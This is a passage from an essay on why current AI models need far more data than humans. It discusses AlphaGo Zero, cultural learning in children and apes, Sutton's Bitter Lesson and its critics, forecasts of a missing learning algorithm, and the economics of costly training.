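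A network of the same design, trained only on human games, predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Human games hadn't saved the 2016 program much self-play either, since it used 30 million self-play games just to learn to judge positions. However, AlphaGo Zero used far more computation on each game.

AlphaGo Zero still used a good deal of knowledge supplied by people, which Silver and colleagues list. They gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves and score the result. Its network received the board as a 19-by-19 image. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so each position gives eight equivalent ones.

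People also supplied the search method, and the program was much weaker without it. A larger version trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the usual formula for such ratings, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

| What people supplied | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | A current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | 30 million positions from human games | None | Trillions of words, plus expert demonstrations |
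| A standard of success | The rules of Go | The rules of Go | Ratings, rubrics and automatic tests |
| Somewhere to practise | Simulated games | Simulated games | Software built for each kind of task |
| A form for the input | The board, with hand-made features | The board and recent moves | Text cut into tokens |
| A way of looking ahead | Tree search | Tree search | Usually none, apart from written reasoning |

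Go programs turned out not to need human examples because the rules determine who won, so a computer can score millions of games without human judges. No rule determines whether a market report is good, so companies pay for rubrics. A language model also needs text to learn a language before it can practise using it.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are chases where one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes all the way across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in its training. A likely reason for the difference is that a teacher can explain a ladder to a beginner in a minute.

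### What people get from one another

Such lessons come from what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls cumulative cultural evolution. *The SocialAI school* explains his view that tools, institutions and languages develop through changes made over many generations, and that children can adopt them because they are good at learning from others. A child learning to multiply, for example, does not have to invent counting first.

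The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people often benefit from knowledge that nobody fully understands. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grate it, wash it and leave parts of it to stand for two days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but enough poison remains to do harm over many years. A cook who skipped the slow steps and just boiled the root would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. Even the most efficient learner would therefore get this wrong from personal experience alone, and would do better to copy their elders.

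Copying can't explain how the recipe began. Henrich suggests that families varied their methods, sometimes by accident, and that others copied the healthier families. This is plausible, but nobody recorded it happening.

If human intelligence depends this much on culture, young children should outperform other apes more at learning from others than at understanding objects. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tests involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding gestures. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical tests right. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent.

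*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers were compared with much more experienced animals. The toddlers had an advantage on the social tests because the experimenters were human. The tests may also be too coarse to show how intelligent an animal is. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. A tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tests is less informative if monkeys do almost as well. The social difference is too large for these problems to explain entirely, but they make its size uncertain.

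It is also unclear how the difference arises. Herrmann and colleagues proposed that humans evolved special skills for taking part in culture. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found some support for a related idea. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species, even though both groups lived in zoos. But Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, describes a simpler explanation. A human baby is alert long before it can move around, so it spends its first year watching its carers, while a young chimpanzee can go off and explore. On this account, babies could become unusually social because of what they have to look at, even without special skills for learning from people.

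### Learning a task by being told

People can also learn from instructions. Kumar (2026) points out in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* that adults can often do a new task correctly on the first attempt after someone describes it. Macaques may need many rewarded trials to learn which response goes with which picture.

Much of this difference comes from how much information the learner receives. Suppose four pictures each go with a different one of four buttons. There are 24 possible pairings, so identifying the right one takes log₂24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A monkey that learns only whether each press was right gets at most one bit per trial, so even with perfect reasoning it can't be sure of finding the pairing in fewer than five trials. One sentence can tell a person the whole pairing, but a person without instructions would also need several trials.

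Kumar proposes that humans evolved a bias for following instructions. Part of his evidence is that children copy more faithfully than chimpanzees. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed both how to get a reward out of a box, including some pointless steps. Children copied the pointless steps whether the box was opaque or transparent. Chimpanzees also copied them when the box was opaque, but skipped them when it was transparent and they could see that the steps did nothing.

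He also notes that dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and that puppies outperform young wolves. This suggests that selection can make an animal attend to human signals. The bonobo Kanzi could carry out spoken requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" about as well as a toddler, so apes can learn some of this skill with enough exposure to people.

The first-attempt successes are well established, but the evolved bias is conjecture. Kumar lists predictions that would test it. For example, disrupting the front of the brain while someone hears instructions should impair new tasks but not practised ones. That result would show where the brain handles instructions, but not whether the ability is innate. Children could also learn it during the years they spend with adults who tell them what to do and praise them for doing it.

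Kumar's own comparison with language models points towards learning. GPT-3 often failed to follow plain requests, so in 2022 OpenAI trained it further on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors, and then on human rankings of its answers. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original 175-billion-parameter model. A modest number of examples can therefore give a general learner that already knows a language a strong tendency to follow instructions.

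### Are models a way of passing on knowledge?

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models should be seen as cultural technologies, like writing and print, and not as intelligent agents. They also compare these models to markets, because a model summarizes what millions of writers wrote much as a price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and both summaries lose detail. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, describes such models as "a new form of information retrieval".

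They thought in 2025 that existing systems were very far from making discoveries and that larger models wouldn't change this, though they don't deny that a machine could one day make them. People have to find things out before anyone can pass them on. As they put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi added in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that models trained for good average performance will do worse on anything really new.

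That same month, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had stood for almost 80 years. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement he found was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 16 exactly one unit away. In bigger grids, a point can have more others at the same distance, but the number of pairs one unit apart still grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

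The model found arrangements that do. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then worked out that the number of pairs can grow as fast as n^1.014, which means about 1 per cent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose and had no special training in mathematics.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the model's proof. A grid point can be written as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and Erdős's method uses more and more prime numbers within that number system. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. Mathematicians already knew that suitable systems existed, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Nearly everything the proof used therefore came from earlier human work,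 which the model's paper didn't properly credit.

The nine mathematicians differ on how original the combination was. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with their expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time looking, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. Sawin explains that experts might give up because the obvious generalisation gives the same result as Erdős's grid in any single number system. Timothy Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints, the first being to look for a counterexample. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

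Another system later reached the same central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a run with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. The system carried its partial results and failed attempts through 15 rounds, but the people running it already knew that the conjecture was false.

In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI had so far produced only counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. One example was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which was hard to find but easy to check. The paper was confident that AI would one day develop new theories as well, and guessed that this would happen fairly soon.

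Farrell and colleagues are right about where models get their knowledge, but these results show that models do more than pass it on. Nobody could have retrieved the unit distance disproof from a library, because nobody had written it. Human mathematicians also build almost everything from inherited ideas, and we still credit them with discoveries. According to *Mathematics is not rational really*, Gowers and Thomas Hales likewise regard the AI as the legitimate author of the counterexample.

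### Teaching that fits the learner

The more important difference between children and models is how they receive what others know. A parent can know what a child has already learned and rephrase an explanation the child misunderstands, but a writer can't do either for a model trained on the text. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the psychologist Laura Schulz sees learning as an exchange in which children ask questions, interpret gestures and adjust what they say to what the other person knows.

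In the earlier example of finding the point where "no" changes to "yes", a learner needed about 2,000 random examples, or ten if it could choose its own questions. With a teacher who already knows the answer, it needs only two, the last "no" and the first "yes". Somebody still had to find that point, but the learner doesn't have to repeat the search.

Teaching that adjusts to the learner also helps with real skills. In 1978 the psychologist David Wood and colleagues taught three- and four-year-olds to build a pyramid from interlocking blocks. One group got more specific help after each failure and less specific help after each success. Those children were later better at building the pyramid alone than children who had received only demonstrations or only spoken instructions. The experiment was small and didn't measure how much experience such teaching saves over a childhood.

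Models get some training matched to their level. AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent about as strong as itself, and developers often choose practice problems that a model solves only some of the time. Companies also commission expert data where a model is weak, but this is more like revising a textbook than tutoring a pupil. The closest thing to a tutor is a user who explains a mistake. The model can usually apply the correction immediately, but its parameters stay the same unless a developer later trains it on the conversation.

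## What do the gaps imply for building more general AI?

If children learn quickly because they start with useful assumptions, engineers could try building the same assumptions into machines, but if the reason is a better learning algorithm, it makes more sense to look for that. A company that can pay to train on tens of trillions of tokens may decide it doesn't need to do either.

### Should engineers build in what people know?

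The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI always helps at first but eventually always falls behind general methods that use more computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so adding their own knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. But computation gets cheaper so fast that a general method able to use more of it soon overtakes the hand-built one.

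Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only ways of searching and learning. He would leave out ideas about space, objects and other agents, because the world is too complicated for any list of such ideas to be adequate. He cites the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. He also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

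*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) had recommended several of the things that Sutton wanted to leave out. It argues that a human-like learner needs "start-up software" for intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and persist, and for intuitive psychology, such as the expectation that others have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer what the character is trying to get and avoid, and so knows which objects are dangerous before touching them.

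Lake and colleagues also want machines to build causal models, which can explain an event and predict what would have happened otherwise. A learner can extend such models quickly if it makes new concepts out of old ones and gets better at learning with practice.

This conflicts with Sutton less than it seems, because Lake and colleagues are mainly concerned with what a learner should know, while Sutton is mainly concerned with how it should acquire that knowledge. Lake and colleagues leave open whether people's start-up software is innate or learned, and expect that networks could acquire some of it from related tasks.

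The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that researchers still supplied knowledge, only in a different place. People designed the convolutional network to recognise an object anywhere in an image, and a network that had to learn this itself would need far more computation. People also choose and label the training data.

Brooks gives the example of a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge a surface's colour under different lighting. An engineer could build in a correction for lighting, or collect and label enough images for the network to learn one. Brooks counts both as building in knowledge, and wants researchers to compare their total costs, including labour and electricity. By his figures,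 a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

The experiments described earlier support Sutton when data are plentiful and Brooks when they are scarce. McCoy and Griffiths's training on formal languages helped a network learn English mainly when it had little English text. In the chick experiments, convolutional networks learned the task from less varied experience than transformers needed, but transformers learned it too when their experience was rich enough.

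Sutton's examples come from fields where computation was the main limit, or where data became abundant. His argument is weaker where experience is the limit, because the cost of an hour of robot time doesn't fall nearly as fast as the cost of computation.

Brooks correctly predicted that training costs would shut out most universities, but this did not stop progress as he expected. EMPA learned games quickly because its programmers had given it some of Lake's ingredients, the concepts of objects, agents and goals. General-purpose models have since matched people on ARC-AGI-3's new games without anyone programming in such concepts. Machines probably do need something like start-up software, but for tasks like these they can get it from pretraining.

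### Learning from consequences

Six years later, Sutton took his argument further with David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on Go. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that models will soon have used up most of the human text that can still improve them. Text also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from what happens when they act.

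Their example of an early success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about a thousand times as many (100 million) by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the world. A model trained on an expert's ratings of written cake recipes can only learn what the expert thinks will taste good, but if people bake the cakes and say whether they liked them, the model can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would say what they wanted and whether they were satisfied, and a second network would learn how much each measurement should count. Such an agent would learn for years instead of starting afresh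 with each conversation.

This approach produces more data but doesn't reduce how much a system needs. It works well for proofs, because a computer can check millions of them. But an assistant that waits three months to see whether an exercise plan worked will get only forty results from one user in ten years. It could pool results from many users, though what works for one may not work for another. It could also practise in a world model, as Silver and Sutton suggest, but it would need real results to make that model accurate.

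"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, acknowledges that earlier reinforcement-learning programs did not progress from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. It argues that today's technology is good enough to do this with suitable algorithms. But its plan to have agents learn mainly from their own experience makes data efficiency more important when that experience is slow and expensive to collect.

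### Is an algorithm missing?

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and doom 1*, expects a very different kind of algorithm to replace language models. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar layered structure. He thinks it starts out more or less random and uses much the same algorithm to learn vision, language and movement. The instructions for building the cortex fit in a small genome. People also went from hunting to farming to rockets without any redesign of the brain.

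He infers that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet. He guesses that it will run at human level and human speed on about one consumer gaming graphics card. He thinks this hardware will be enough even to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.

The small genome is good evidence that the algorithm is short, but not that it takes little computation to run. A short program can need an enormous amount, as Solomonoff induction does. Byrnes's estimate depends on how much useful computation he thinks the brain does, which he argues for elsewhere.

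A comment on *Foom and doom 1* puts a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations. A gaming card that does 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly 48 years to do that many. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the same card could do a thousandth of that in about five months. The two running times differ by a factor of about 120.

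Another reader objects that storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes. That is about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. But this estimate again assumes one parameter per synapse, which is little more than a guess.

The essay in the debate with Byrnes argues that no major algorithm is missing. It argues that known methods, such as world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks, can close most of the gap, but that most of them save data by using more computation. On this view, training human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card.

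In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", because even an infinitely large version of today's models would need far more data than a person. He agrees with Byrnes that scaling up current models won't be enough, but doesn't forecast how much computation a better method would take.

| View | What would close the gap | Computing power needed for training | Effect of limiting access to computing power |
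|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | An undiscovered algorithm like the brain's | About one gaming card | Very little |
| The essay replying to Byrnes | Mostly known methods, combined and scaled up | At least 1,000 times the best consumer card | Could restrain training, but perhaps not the use of trained models |
| Patel | A method that learns on a different scaling curve | No estimate | No prediction |

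If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train such an AI once the algorithm is known, so governments would gain little from knowing where the large data centres are and what they are running. He also considers it very unlikely that governments would regulate researchers who publish small experiments. One reader adds that limits on computing power might bring the new algorithm sooner, because companies that couldn't build bigger models would have to look for better methods.

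If the essay is right, such limits would remain useful for controlling training. But the essay suggests a finished model might fit on a consumer graphics card, so governments would also have to worry about stolen or published models.

So far, the evidence on data and computation fits the essay better, because the largest measured savings in data took an enormous amount of computation. But those savings were far smaller than the gap in language data, so it is too early to say known methods are enough. Saving data doesn't always require more computation, since training on cellular automata saved both. Byrnes says data efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting such low computing needs, so a different explanation of the gap wouldn't refute his forecast.

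However, he also expected in 2025 that language models would remain research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software, rather than become autonomous researchers. That is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 2026. The disproof doesn't prove that language models can reach human-level intelligence in general, but it makes it more likely that they will help find whatever replaces them.

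The gap alone is also weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. Yarrow Bouchard, another critic of current methods, agrees with Byrnes that something fundamental is missing. Byrnes thinks finding it could lead to superhuman AI within two years, while Bouchard concludes that general AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

### Companies that are betting on data efficiency

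Investors have put a lot of money into the idea that a better method exists. The best-known example is Flapping Airplanes, which Asher Spector, his brother Ben and Aidan Smith founded in San Francisco in late 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, before it had a product. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent.

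The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. That is close to the ratio of words models train on to words people encounter, but the corrected ratio for language is in the hundreds or low thousands, so the company's target is probably harder than it needs to be.

Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data than current models. A hundredth of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would still be about 250 billion words, roughly 600 times as many as the most avid reader in Frank's estimates has taken in. Tworek told reporters that he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there.

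Other new companies have related aims. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on world models, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver has also started a company to build an AI that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself.

These valuations reflect investors' hopes and aren't evidence of a solution. Flapping Airplanes' public statements in October were about its aims and getting more work out of each chip. The best measurements so far come from Q Labs' Slowrun contest and academic work such as Kim and colleagues'. Both mostly use familiar methods more intensively.

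### Why wasteful training can still pay

A company can train a model very wastefully and still make money, because it pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as it likes. Suppose training costs T dollars, each job costs r dollars to run, and a person would charge h dollars for the same job. Over n jobs, the model is cheaper if

T/n + r < h

With hypothetical costs of $1 billion to train a model, $1 per job to run it and $50 per job for a person, the model becomes cheaper after about 20.4 million jobs.

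| Number of jobs | Training cost per job if training costs $1 billion | Training cost per job if training costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| 20 million | $50 | 5 cents |
| 2 billion | 50 cents | A twentieth of a cent |

Cutting the cost of training by a factor of 1,000 would save less than 50 cents a job if that cost is spread over 2 billion jobs. The saving would help the company, but it could already charge far less than a person would.

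A person can't spread the cost of learning like this. Someone who does ten jobs a day, 250 days a year, for forty years will do 100,000 of them, so a billion-dollar education would add $10,000 to the cost of each. Patel imagines a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub before being useful. Nobody would pay to train that person, but it makes sense to train a model that way, because developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

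AI's progress in mathematics and software during 2026 fits this argument. Models disproved the unit distance conjecture, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and took on longer programming jobs. There is no sign that they learned mathematics from as little material as a mathematician does. In both fields a computer can check much of the work, so developers can let a model practise on a huge number of problems and keep the solutions that work.

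Patel doubts that this will work for every job. Software engineers often face problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Patel leaves open whether models that learn inefficiently can find out how to learn efficiently.

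### Where data are still scarce

Spreading the cost works only if the company can get enough data. Text has been unusually easy to get. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, and its finding that training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a training set of 33 trillion tokens would match the whole stock in about 19 months.

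Robotics has no such stock. One common way to create data is to record a robot's movements and camera images while a person operates it by remote control. The recordings match what that robot can do, but each one takes up the time of a robot and a person. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they handle objects clumsily. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

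If an operator and a robot together cost $30 an hour, a million hours of recordings would cost $30 million. If only a tenth of the recordings were useful, a million useful hours would cost $300 million. A large company could afford that for common tasks such as folding laundry, but not for every unusual task in every factory. A person who can learn to operate the same robot in a few hours has a large advantage on those unusual tasks.

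A rare language has too few speakers to produce enough data to train a model in the usual way, however much money is spent collecting it. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers. If 200 people each spoke 16,000 words a day and someone recorded all of it for ten years, the result would be about 12 billion words, less than a 2,000th of DeepSeek's training text. Models can make up for some of the missing data with what they have learned from other languages, as Gemini did when it translated Kalamang using a grammar book. But translating with a book at hand is much easier than speaking the language, which Kalamang children learn to do from tens of millions of words.

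Data are also scarce when a job keeps changing, because the formula then includes only the jobs done before the model needs retraining. If an update costs $1 million, the rules change every month and the model does 10,000 jobs a month, training adds $100 to the cost of each job, twice what the person in the example charges. A model can often read the new rules in its context instead, which costs very little. This works if someone has written the rules down and the model identifies which of its old notes no longer apply.

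Often nobody has written down the knowledge a job requires. For an AI that has to run a restaurant, Byrnes expects that developers of language models would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Human owners learn the job without either. They also learn which supplier delivers late and which regulars hate waiting. This knowledge is useful in only one restaurant, so developers couldn't spread the cost of teaching it to a model across other customers.
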